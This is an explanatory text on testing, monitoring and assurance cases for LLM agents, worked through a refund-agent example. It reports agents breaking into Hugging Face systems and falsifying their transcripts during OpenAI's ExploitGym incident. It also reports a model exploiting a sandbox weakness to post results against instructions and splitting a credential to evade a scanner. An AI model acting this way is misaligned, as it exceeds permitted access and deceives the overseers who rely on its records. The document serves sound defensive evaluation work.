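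The set-ups with no notes and with warnings differed by 10 points in the first series of tests and not at all in the second. With both series combined, the difference was 5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 12. The set-ups with summaries and with warnings differed by 18 points in the first series, which looked statistically significant, but by 3 points in the opposite direction in the second. On the second attempt, when there were notes to use, all three set-ups succeeded on 54 per cent of tasks in the first series and on 51 to 54 per cent in the second.

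Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared the upper end of that interval, 12 points, with ten published gains from multi-agent designs, and seven of the gains were smaller. This is a good reason to repeat comparisons of such designs, but it doesn't show that the gains are illusory. The ten results come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and measures, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy stress that any of the gains may be real in its original setting. The noise also varied in their own tests. In smaller trials of 30 tasks, the gaps were about zero for airline customers and as large as 20 points with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Richard and colleagues therefore claim more than the comparison supports when they take it to mean that seven of ten recent designs have effects below run-to-run noise.

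Confirming a small improvement takes many tasks. If the success rate starts at 50 per cent and both set-ups attempt the same tasks, a test needs 249 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, and 1,003 for the same chance of detecting a 5-point one. The retail benchmark that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used has 114 tasks.

Suppose the checking agent halves the shop's failure rate, from 2.9 to 1.45 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting this, the shop would need about 1,600 requests with the agent and another 1,600 without it. The shop can avoid most of these runs by testing the agent on decisions already known to be right or wrong. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy similarly recommend measuring coordination only on attempts in which the mechanism had something to act on.

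### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had its own task, but agents began exchanging messages through a shared internal service. Some eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that the incident involved about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

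In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22 per cent) no model has ever solved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the benchmark's creators had suspected that a few tasks might be impossible, and the models reached the same conclusion. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from those 198, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other.

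OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most the models could do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the exchange of messages. An agent that had read another's messages could use what the other had found, so its run was no longer an independent trial. This made the runs a poor basis for statistics.

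These figures come from a review of past events, not an experiment that varied one condition at a time. The conditions also overlap, since an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep working. To separate their effects, testers would need to run all eight combinations of possible or impossible tasks, short or long working time, and messages or no messages. The models' training also contributed. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and thinks this developed from training in which cooperating through an official tool had been useful.

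After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The measured rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the production harness and system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives a model in its products. The result is preliminary, and the technical report says in one place that the harness is ChatGPT's and in another that it belongs to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Because the harness and the prompt changed together, it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

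Both measurements can be right, because they describe different systems. The lower one is more relevant to customers, and the higher one to OpenAI's own researchers, who run models with lighter instructions. Confirming a fall from, say, 10 per cent to below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without an incident, by the 3/n rule.

OpenAI also tested a kind of checking agent on records of the incident. In its auto-review system, a second model examines tool calls that need special permission before the harness carries them out. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But the agents in those records never had to respond to a reviewer, and they might have behaved differently if one had blocked their actions.

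### Testing the wiring and the handovers

The shop can treat the connections between its agents as another factor. The level "present" in its table covers several designs. The checking agent might see only the refund agent's summary, or the customer's record as well, or it might reach its own decision before it sees the proposal. Replacing "present" with these three levels would double the table to 6,912 combinations, so the testers would probably use a covering array. However, Richard and colleagues caution that the interaction rule is least tested for connections of this kind.

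If a checking agent does better when it sees the customer's record, the reason could be either the extra information or the different connection. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites research in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often matched or beat multi-agent systems at much lower cost. The shop should therefore also test the refund agent alone, with every record the pair would see.

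To test a handover, testers can take a correct message from an earlier run, introduce one fault and let the other agents continue. In the headphones case, they might change the delivery date, remove the order number or replace the 30-day limit with the old 14-day one. They then record whether the next agent corrects the fault, passes it on or makes it worse. Richard and colleagues suggest using the 14 failures that Cemri and colleagues identified as a checklist, and replaying mistakes from earlier runs.

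Testers should inject the same fault at several points in a chain. If three agents check work in turn and each catches 60 per cent of the errors that reach it, 6.4 per cent of errors survive (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if each approval makes the next agent less likely to question an error, so that the agents catch 60, 40 and 20 per cent, three times as many survive, or 19.2 per cent (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8). A test of the first handover alone would give the same result in both cases.

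Injected faults may be easier to catch than real ones. If a tester changes only the delivery date in a message, the rest of the message may contradict it, whereas an agent that has misread a document usually writes a message that is consistent with its mistake. Replaying real mistakes avoids this problem, but it covers only mistakes that somebody has already noticed.

Testers can also alter messages without choosing a specific error in advance. In *fuzzing*, they generate many variations of a message, for example by rewording it, reordering its facts or cutting it short, and measure how the next agent's decisions change. This can reveal which handovers are fragile, as long as the testers also repeat the original message to see how much the decisions vary when it stays the same. They can't try every possible wording, however.

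Deliberate misuse is also a risk. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that people could misuse a combination of models even when each was safe by itself, and argued that adversarial testing should not stop at single models. They studied people who deliberately combine models, but Richard and colleagues draw the same conclusion about assemblies. The shop's testers could play a dishonest customer and see whether her claims reach the checking agent as if the refund agent had verified them. They could also give the two agents conflicting goals, or make one of them unreliable.

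Richard and colleagues consider this kind of testing immature. It covers only the scenarios that testers think of, and there is no public, common protocol for it. The results also apply only to the set of agents tested, so the shop has to test again when it adds another agent.

### Contracts between agents

A *contract* between components sets out what one of them promises about its output and what the next may rely on. It restores some of the specification that testers lose when agents communicate in free text. The shop could require every proposal from the refund agent to include:

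- an order number that exists
- an amount no higher than the price paid
- the delivery date in the customer's record
- the version of the policy document that the agent used
- the decision and the reason for it

Ordinary software can check most of this before the checking agent sees the proposal. In the headphones case, the software would compare the policy version with the current one and stop the wrongful refusal without relying on a model's judgement.

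If the contract didn't require the policy version, the refusal would pass, because the order number and delivery date are right and 14 days is a plausible limit. According to Richard and colleagues, the main weakness of checks at handovers is that they catch values that are malformed or out of range but miss values that are well formed and wrong. Contracts therefore work best where software can compare a value with an independent record.

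A strict format can also make a model perform worse. Orogat and colleagues found that requiring models to write their plans in a fixed format reduced accuracy by up to 32 points. Weaker models lost accuracy mainly because they broke the format, not because they reasoned badly. Frontier models never broke it. Orogat and colleagues recommend a fixed format only where the next component needs one, as a payment service does.

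Contracts can also record authority. Richard and colleagues discuss protocols that record, at each handover, who delegated a task, to whom and with what result. If the shop pays a refund it shouldn't have, such a record would show whether the checking agent approved the refund or never received the request.

A contract that promises a rate has to specify the conditions in which the rate holds. Suppose a supplier promises that its checking agent misses no more than 5 per cent of wrong decisions, but has measured this only on its own examples. The shop can't multiply that figure by its refund agent's 2.9 per cent failure rate to work out how many wrong decisions will get through, because the refund agent's mistakes may be the ones the checking agent tends to miss. The promise needs to cover mistakes made by a stated version of this refund agent, with the documents and notes both agents will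 use.

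## Keeping test results valid after release

The shop's agent fails in 2.9 per cent of real requests, but this figure is for one version of the system, with the documents, notes and customers it had during the tests. Any of these can change after release, which can make the figure wrong even if the testers made no mistake.

### Four ways a result goes out of date

The shop may change the system itself, for example by adding a line to the agent's standing instructions. It knows about the change but may misjudge its effect. One cause of the Claude Code complaints was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions to see the effect of each, and one evaluation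 showed a 3 per cent drop.

A connected service can change without anyone telling the shop. The payment company may rename a field, or a supplier may update a model without changing the model's name.

Memory can change an agent's behaviour while every version number stays the same. Richard and colleagues imagine a military agent that maintains a picture of the situation from one officer's watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside its observations without marking which are which, so the next officer can't judge how reliable the picture is. Freezing the memory would keep the old test results valid, but the officers need an up-to-date picture.

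The customers may change too. If only the proportions of the tested kinds of request change, the testers can reweight their old results, but they need to run new tests for any kind of request they haven't tested.

### Recording the configuration

To notice these changes, the shop needs a record of what it tested and of what is running now. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose a standard format. It names the model and describes eight parts of the harness: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox that confines the agent, permissions, checks on its work, and the rules for retries and time limits. Developers would record:

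- what they released, with exact versions
- which parts may change without a new release, and on whose authority
- the configuration at the start of each run
- every material change during a run, including who requested and authorised it and whether anyone reversed it
- the configuration and outcome at the end of the run

The developer can store a *hash* of the configuration at the start of a run. A hash is a short code computed from the configuration, and it changes if anything in the configuration changes.

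The format covers the harness but not the environment, so the shop has to add some logs of its own.

| Source of the change | Example | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | A new line in the standing instructions | The release record and the configuration at the start of each run |
| A connected service | A renamed field in the payment tool | The tool's description at the start of each run, and logged calls and replies |
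| Memory | A note that a customer asked too late | Saved notes at the start and end of each run, with the source of each note |
| Use | More questions about old orders | Weekly counts of each kind of request |

A tool's behaviour can also change while its description stays the same. In an attack known as a rug pull, someone changes a tool that a customer has already vetted and still trusts. A hash of the description might not reveal such a change. The shop could send the same few calls to the payment company's test service every day and compare the replies.

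The records can be wrong. An agent that can switch off an approval step could also leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues therefore want a recorder that the agent cannot alter, and regular checks of the record against the configuration that someone else observes. They cite the independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The commands in the falsified parts differed from the ones the agents had executed.

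### Choosing which tests to repeat

Because an agent's output depends on everything in its input, an old test result still holds if the change would not have altered anything the agent received in that test. This suggests a procedure:

1. Compare the current configuration with the one from the last full test and list the differences.
2. Use the logs to find the tests that each difference affects, such as those in which the agent called a changed tool.
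3. Repeat those tests, and add new ones for any new level.
4. Compare the failure rates with the old ones.

Suppose the payment company adds a fourth response, "pending", which means that it has accepted the refund but not yet sent the money. The number of combinations rises from 3,456 to 4,608. The new level forms a pair with each of the 20 levels of the other seven factors (4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2). Each test covers seven of these pairs, and the four request types need a test each, so the minimum is four tests. These four are enough:

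| Test | Request | Record | Payment | Policy | Note | Language | Harness | Checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | whole order | 15–30 days | pending | current | none | English | new | no |
| B | one item | up to 14 days | pending | outdated | correct | Spanish | present | yes |
| C | no order named | over 30 days | pending | both | wrong | English | present | yes |
| D | question only | refunded | pending | current | none | Spanish | new | no |

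Running each of the four tests nine times takes 36 minutes, compared with three hours for all 20 tests. A correct agent pays only in tests A and B, so only those two show how it handles a pending refund. The four tests leave most of the 169 new triples uncovered, and covering them all would take at least 16 tests.

The shortcut works only if the 16 old results are still valid. If the payment company also rewrites the tool's description to explain "pending", the new text enters the model's input in every run, even when the customer only asks a question, so the shop has to repeat the whole suite. The same applies to a new model, new standing instructions or an additional tool. A new policy document affects every test in which the agent searches the archive, because it can change what the search returns.

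Small changes can also interact. Anthropic found that its instruction about length, combined with other changes to the instructions, had hurt the quality of code. Even if the shop retests after each small change, it should repeat the full suite from time to time.

### Comparing failure rates

In ordinary software, a test that passed on the old version and fails on the new one usually points to a fault. With an agent, this can happen even when the update made no difference. If a combination fails in 10 per cent of runs both before and after an update, one run before it and one after will show a pass followed by a failure 9 per cent of the time.

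Testers therefore have to run each version many times and compare the rates. For a one-sided test, the number of runs needed for each version is about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 10 per cent risk of missing a real decline, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282. Detecting a fall from 93 to 71 per cent takes 48 runs of each version, but a fall from 90 to 87 per cent takes about 1,900. If the shop wants to know whether its failure rate has doubled from 2.9 to 5.8 per cent, it needs about 840.

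Checking many tests separately makes false alarms more likely. If the shop compares 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. The shop can require stronger evidence from each test, which takes more runs, or combine the results into one comparison.

### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* presents software that automates this kind of comparison. It reports "fail" if the decline is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the tester chose, "pass" if the decline is not significant and there were enough runs to detect one, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A person then reviews the inconclusive results.

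The rule will detect a decline of exactly the minimum size no more than about half the time. *AgentAssay* includes a proof that, with enough runs, the rule will detect such a decline with the chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. But chance makes the measured decline smaller than the minimum about half the time, and the rule then can't report "fail". A tester who wants to detect a 10-point decline should set the minimum well below 10 points.

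To save runs, the software can use a *sequential test*, a method from the 1940s that updates a running total after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one, with the same risks of error as before. Each success lowers the total by 0.12 and each failure raises it by 0.69. The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Twenty successes in a row from the start are enough to pass, but each failure cancels out about six successes.

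*AgentAssay* also measures how much of the agent's behaviour the tests have covered. Besides the share of tools used, it has four measures:

- **Paths:** the number of different action sequences in the tests, divided by an estimate of how many exist.
- **States:** the number of different situations the agent has reached, on a scale that rises more slowly as the number grows.
- **Boundaries:** the share of the tools' extreme input values that the tests have tried.
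- **Models:** the share of the intended models that the testers have tried.

The formula for estimating the number of paths comes from ecology, where researchers use it to work out how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests produced d different paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). With 20 paths, of which eight occurred once and four twice, the estimated total is 28 and coverage is 20 out of 28, or 71 per cent. If the next test finds a new path, the estimated total rises to about 31 and coverage falls to 67 per cent, although the testers have learned more about the agent.

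The experiments consisted of 7,605 runs of five models on three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and programming), and cost $227. The main comparison used four of the models.

| Method | Average runs per check | Average cost | Reported chance of detecting a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test and behaviour profile | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
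| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The behaviour profile summarises each run in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost. The software compares the average profiles of two sets of runs. The comparison could reveal a change that does not affect the success rate, such as an agent that starts searching the policy archive three times instead of once.

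These results do not show that the software detects regressions. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent, so the first two methods had no decline to find. The experiments did not include a deliberately worsened agent, so some of the changes the profile detected may have been false alarms.

The savings are also less general than they look. The number of runs was always 22 because a sequential test ends as early as possible when an agent never fails. *AgentAssay* estimates that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate would need about 52 runs if the required rate were also 90 per cent. The method in the last row reuses old runs, which can't show how a new version behaves, so, as *AgentAssay* acknowledges, only the old version's runs can come from storage and the new version needs new ones.

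### Releasing a new version in stages

In a staged release, the shop gives the new version a small share of requests while the old version handles the rest. This can reveal failures in conditions the testers never listed. Suppose the shop receives 500 requests a day, sends 5 per cent of them to the new version and has staff check the outcomes. Detecting a doubled failure rate would then take just over three weeks. Sending half the requests to the new version would shorten this to less than four days, but a badly broken version would reach 250 customers a day instead of 25.

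A short stage misses failures that are rare or take time to develop. A wrong note written in the first week may do no harm until the customer returns in the fifth week. A trial of short, continuous sessions would also have missed the Claude Code bug.

False alarms arise if the first customers differ from the rest, for example because they volunteered, so the shop should assign requests at random. False alarms also become more likely if staff check the results every day and stop at the first significant difference. A sequential test avoids this because its limits allow for repeated checks.

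The shop should also record which version handled each request. The three changes to Claude Code reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might make the agent less capable.

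### Monitoring inputs and behaviour

Richard and colleagues observe that monitoring of a system's input data is more mature than monitoring of an agent's behaviour. A shop that monitored only its agent's inputs would notice an increase in Spanish requests, but not that the agent had started refusing refunds for 20-day-old orders. The shop should also track behaviour, such as the share of requests refused, the number of tool calls and the error rate, and compare these measurements with the variation it found in repeated runs before release.

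Monitoring both the requests an agent receives and its responses helps to explain a change in its behaviour. If refusals rise after Christmas because more customers are returning old orders, the agent may be working correctly, and an alarm based on refusals alone would be false. If the requests have not changed, the cause is more likely to be the model, a connected service or the agent's memory.

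Behaviour monitoring can still miss a wrong decision that looks normal. In the headphones case, the agent wrongly refused after looking up the order and searching the policy, the same steps it should take before refusing a 40-day-old order. The shop can find such mistakes by tracking refusals separately for each order age and having staff check a random sample.

Monitors that keep updating their baseline from recent data can miss slow changes. If the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, a monitor that compares each week with the previous four may never raise an alarm, although the rate will have risen by more than five points after a year. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed baseline as well. They also note that nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests.

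### Comparing the system with a frozen copy

One fixed reference is a copy of the whole system as the shop tested it, with the same model, configuration and starting memory. From time to time, the shop gives the copy a sample of real requests and compares the copy's decisions with those of the system in use. The copy needs a simulated payment service so that it cannot pay customers a second time.

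If both systems see the same documents and service responses, this comparison works well for detecting the effects of accumulated memory. But it won't detect mistakes that both systems make. For example, both may refuse the same customer if an old policy document enters a shared archive. The shop may also be unable to freeze the model if another company hosts it and later withdraws that version.

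Some disagreements happen by chance. If each system failed at random on 2.9 per cent of requests, exactly one of them would be wrong on about 5.6 per cent, even if the system in use had not changed. The shop can measure this background rate by running the frozen copy twice on the same requests. A disagreement can also mean that the system in use has improved, because a correct note from an earlier conversation may help it decide better.

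### Turning failures into new tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used failures after a limited release to improve its tests. It had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had missed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces while the program was running. Checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each action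 could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access and built evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory and can pause a session. The user can resume the session after a false alarm. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

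Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards detected considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gives no figures. It also warns that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If the action doesn't recur, the replay therefore doesn't prove that the safeguards would have stopped the original.

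OpenAI reports that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. But evaluations built from past incidents over-represent failures that someone has already noticed. A developer who trains on the same cases also can no longer use them as an independent test. If the shop discovers the wrongful headphones refusal after release, it should write several new tests with different products, dates and outdated documents, and keep some of them away from the people who fix the agent.

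### Official guidance on monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March, sets out the US government's view of the subject. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society more widely.

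The report does not prescribe a method. Rao and colleagues found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and workshop participants were often unsure what to measure or what to do when a monitor raised an alarm. Monitoring can also threaten privacy, which matters to a shop whose logs contain customers' messages and payment details.

US federal agencies already have continuous-monitoring requirements, and the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. But Gertler and colleagues point out that none of the laws they examined prescribes a common record of the harness. For now, the shop has to decide for itself which changes invalidate its results, who checks an alarm and who can restore the previous version.

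## Deciding what the tests allow one to claim

The shop's manager has to decide whether the refund agent may keep handling customers' requests. She would like the testers to tell her that it is safe, but their results don't support that claim. They tested one version of the agent in conditions they chose, so they have to explain why the results should apply to the customers who write next month.

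### Claims, evidence and argument

An *assurance case* sets out such an explanation as a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that links the two. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The paper quotes the standard definition, which limits a safety case to one use of a system in one operating environment, so the case doesn't show that the system is safe in general.

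The testers might want to claim that the refund agent fails in fewer than 5 per cent of real requests. Suppose they do 910 runs on requests drawn from the usage profile and find 26 wrong decisions. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate in those conditions is below about 4 per cent. The testers then have to show that the tests match real use. Richard and colleagues name four things that have to match: the system itself, the conditions, the cases sampled and the measures.

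A tidy test environment can fail to match real use. Suppose the simulated payment service always works, the archive holds only the current policy, and the agent starts each run with an empty memory. Every request is then routine, and the agent fails about 1 per cent of the time. Nine failures in 910 runs would support a claim that the agent fails in less than 2 per cent of requests, but it would fail in 2.9 per cent of real ones. The claim would be wrong, despite being clear and based on a correct count, because the tests left out the conditions that cause most failures.

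Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part of an assurance case for an agent. Such arguments usually rest on the eight assumptions described earlier, and agents weaken all of them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI tools may now select, summarise or produce the evidence. If a language model grades the refund runs, for example, the argument also has to include reasons to think the model's grades are right. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which a judge's verdicts changed when researchers reworded the marking instructions without changing their meaning. They recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

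### A broad claim and a narrow one

"The refund agent is safe" names no version, no kind of request and no kind of failure, so hardly any test result could contradict it. The testers could offer the manager this claim instead:

> In the configuration recorded on 1 December 2026 (the present harness and no checking agent), the refund agent makes the wrong decision in fewer than 5 per cent of requests. This claim covers written requests in English or Spanish, each about one delivered order that cost at most $500, as long as no more than 10 per cent of requests are unusual. The evidence is 26 wrong decisions in 910 runs, which supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence. The claim expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, harness, standing instructions, tools or policy documents.

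As before, a request is "unusual" if the payment service fails, the search returns an outdated document, or the agent has a wrong note. If such requests rose to 30 per cent, the failure rate would be 6.7 per cent and the claim would be false, even though nobody had changed the agent. The expiry date, which is a matter of judgement, limits how long the shop relies on the result if something changes and nobody notices.

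The claim covers only wrong decisions. Payments to the wrong person need a separate claim, such as that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, supported by 30,000 runs with no such payment.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends that the claim also state who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. It warns against pooling evidence that is valid under different conditions. For example, 144 runs of the pairwise array would produce about 25 failures. Adding these to the 26 failures in 910 runs would give a failure rate of 4.8 per cent, which describes neither real use nor the array.

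### Restricting the system instead of testing more

If the tests don't support a claim the shop needs, it can run more of them, or it can restrict the system until its existing tests are enough. Suppose it keeps the new harness out of service and passes requests in Spanish to its staff. Fixing these two factors cuts the 3,456 combinations to 864, and the time for ten runs of each from 24 days to six. If the shop also deletes its old policy documents, 288 combinations remain, and ten runs of each take two days.

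A pairwise array for the 864 combinations still needs at least 16 tests, and showing a low failure rate takes as many runs without a failure as before. But the same 16 tests leave fewer triples untested, because the number of possible triples falls from 1,289 to 617.

Other restrictions limit what the agent can do:

| Restriction | What it rules out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of tools | Actions with tools that nobody has tested | An approved tool changes its behaviour |
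| A typed interface, which accepts only an order number and an amount | Refunds to a card number in a customer's message | The agent enters another customer's order |
| A $500 limit on each payment | Any single larger refund | The agent makes several payments |
| A check for earlier refunds before each payment | Paying twice for one order | The check reads an out-of-date record |
| Human approval of refunds over $200 | Large refunds that nobody has seen | The supervisor approves without reading |

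Ordinary software can enforce most of these rules between the model's output and the action, so they hold even if the model misunderstands them. Richard and colleagues describe one design in which engineers do the harder work before release, by proving that a written policy has the properties they want. During use, software only has to compare each proposed action with the policy.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes another restriction, *runtime assurance*. Engineers pair a machine-learning model that performs well on average with a less capable but more dependable alternative. A monitor selects which of the two to use for each input.

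The shop's alternative could be its staff. Suppose a monitor sends them 80 per cent of the unusual requests and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the routine ones. If the unusual requests it misses are no harder than the others, the agent's failures fall from 2.9 to about 1.3 per cent of all requests:

85.5% × 1% + 2% × 20% = 1.255%.

Staff would then handle 12.5 per cent of requests, or about 63 a day if the shop receives 500.

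This also gives the testers more to test. The Department of Defense wants them to verify that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the switch happens in time, and that the alternative can handle the cases it receives. In the shop, the monitor may miss a wrong note, and the staff would receive mostly the difficult cases.

### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback of excluding requests is that the agent becomes less useful. Customers who write in Spanish would wait for staff, and a customer with a $600 order would get no help from the agent at all. If the shop excludes every difficult request, the agent may be reliable only on requests a simple form could handle.

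Checking decisions properly takes a lot of time. A supervisor who spent two minutes on each of 500 decisions a day would need nearly 17 hours. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less aware of what is happening and worse at recovering when the automation fails. They recommend recording how often supervisors reject a recommendation, and why. If every decision went to a supervisor, about 100 a week would be wrong, so a week without rejections would suggest that she was missing errors. The shop could also add some decisions it knows to be wrong and count how many she rejects.

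Rules also cannot fully express what the shop wants. Richard and colleagues point out that a natural-language goal is less precise than a property engineers can prove, so they would use formal rules for the system's outer limits. The shop wants its agent to treat customers correctly, but the rules in the table mostly prevent bad payments. When the agent wrongly refused the headphones refund, it broke none of these rules, because it used approved tools and paid nobody. If the shop relied on these rules alone, its agent might never overpay but still refuse hundreds of valid refunds.

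### What 240 testing practices can support

Richard and colleagues derived ten claims that an assurance case for a military agent might need, then looked for methods that could support them. Besides the 240 documented practices, they searched the research literature and interviewed a dozen experts. They concluded that the public record does not support broad claims about a whole system, but that four narrower kinds of claim are recoverable if the methods mature:

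| Kind of claim | Refund example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system works within a stated role and conditions | It decides refunds on single orders of up to $500 | An opponent may create conditions nobody listed |
| Testers can recognise a bad trajectory even if the final answer looks right | They notice that the agent opened another customer's record | Reviewing each step is slow and costly |
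| Software checks the most serious actions first | The payment tool rejects anything over $500 | Only precise rules work |
| Variation between runs stays within a stated range | Repeating a request changes the decision in at most 5 per cent of runs | A good average can hide one very unstable request |

The review found no method that could fully specify correct reasoning in an open-ended mission. It also found no accepted way to tell a sensible change of priorities from a misunderstanding of the commander's intent, since both can produce the same orders. It did not cover the studies of people needed to assess whether human supervision works, so for now military commitments to human oversight rest on an operator being present.

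Many of the newer methods exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them for military command. The shop can probably support more of these claims with existing methods than a military planner can, because most of its decisions have a right answer that staff can look up.

### The US defence guidebook

In February 2025, the Department of Defense published its guidebook for government teams that test AI systems during development. It starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Engineers know to test an aircraft more closely near the speed of sound, where its behaviour can change abruptly, but no comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning model's behaviour will do so.

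The department therefore asks testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods. A planned set of experiments may be enough to measure the average, but to find the worst case, testers should search for failures between the planned points, using each result to choose the next test. The guidebook warns that covering arrays and other standard designs may not capture the full range of behaviour, which supports the earlier advice to supplement the shop's pairwise array with a search for failures.

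Testers should also join a project early, while developers are still choosing data and measures of success, and continue after release. This means paying for test teams and equipment that a project would once have given up, and keeping test data from the system's whole history. The guidebook has little guidance on agents built on language models. It describes the testing of generative AI as in its infancy and leaves fuller coverage to later editions.

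The department does not appear to have replaced it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the guidebook but no successor in entries up to 8 April 2026. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, invited their audience to help with a second version. The Department of Defense later published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025, but this excludes business systems and decision aids that do not act physically, so it would not cover a refund agent or a military agent that only advises a commander.

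Both guidebooks are advisory. The Department of Defense's undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that the responsible office has no formally approved policy yet and refers readers to the guidebook. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) does set out formal procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which representative users try a system in realistic conditions.

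### Setting the acceptance threshold

Test results cannot determine how many failures are acceptable. US Air Force test plans traditionally contain thresholds, objectives and evaluation criteria, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The shop should likewise set its thresholds before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit.

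The manager may say that the agent must never send money to a stranger. No amount of testing can show that the rate is zero. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 clean runs are still consistent with 1 such payment in 10,000 requests, or one every 20 days at 500 requests a day. Designers therefore have to build the limit into the system. The payment tool could send money only to the card that paid for the order, after checking that the order belongs to the customer who is writing. Testers can check the tool with ordinary software tests.

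For less serious failures, the shop could compare a new version with the present one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison as one kind of argument used in AI safety cases. Suppose the shop will accept a new version if its failure rate is at most one percentage point higher. If both versions have a true failure rate of 2.9 per cent, confirming this takes about 4,800 runs of each, with a 5 per cent risk of accepting a version that is a full point worse and a 10 per cent risk of rejecting an equally good one. As in monitoring, the shop also needs to compare new versions with a fixed earlier one, because small declines add up.

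The shop could also compare the agent with its staff. If staff decide 4 per cent of the same requests wrongly, the agent's error rate of 2.9 per cent is lower, but its errors may be concentrated in one group of customers. Staff mistakes may be scattered, while an agent that keeps finding the old policy document can refuse every customer whose order is between 15 and 30 days old. The shop should therefore also set a limit on the error rate for each important group of requests.

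A single overall rate also treats all mistakes as equally serious. The Department of Defense gives the example of a hypothetical chemical weapons detector. If its developers reward it mainly for never missing an attack, it may raise so many false alarms that soldiers can't use it. A refund agent whose developers penalise only wrongful payments could also learn to refuse too often, so the shop needs separate thresholds for wrongful payments and wrongful refusals.

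### Who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty

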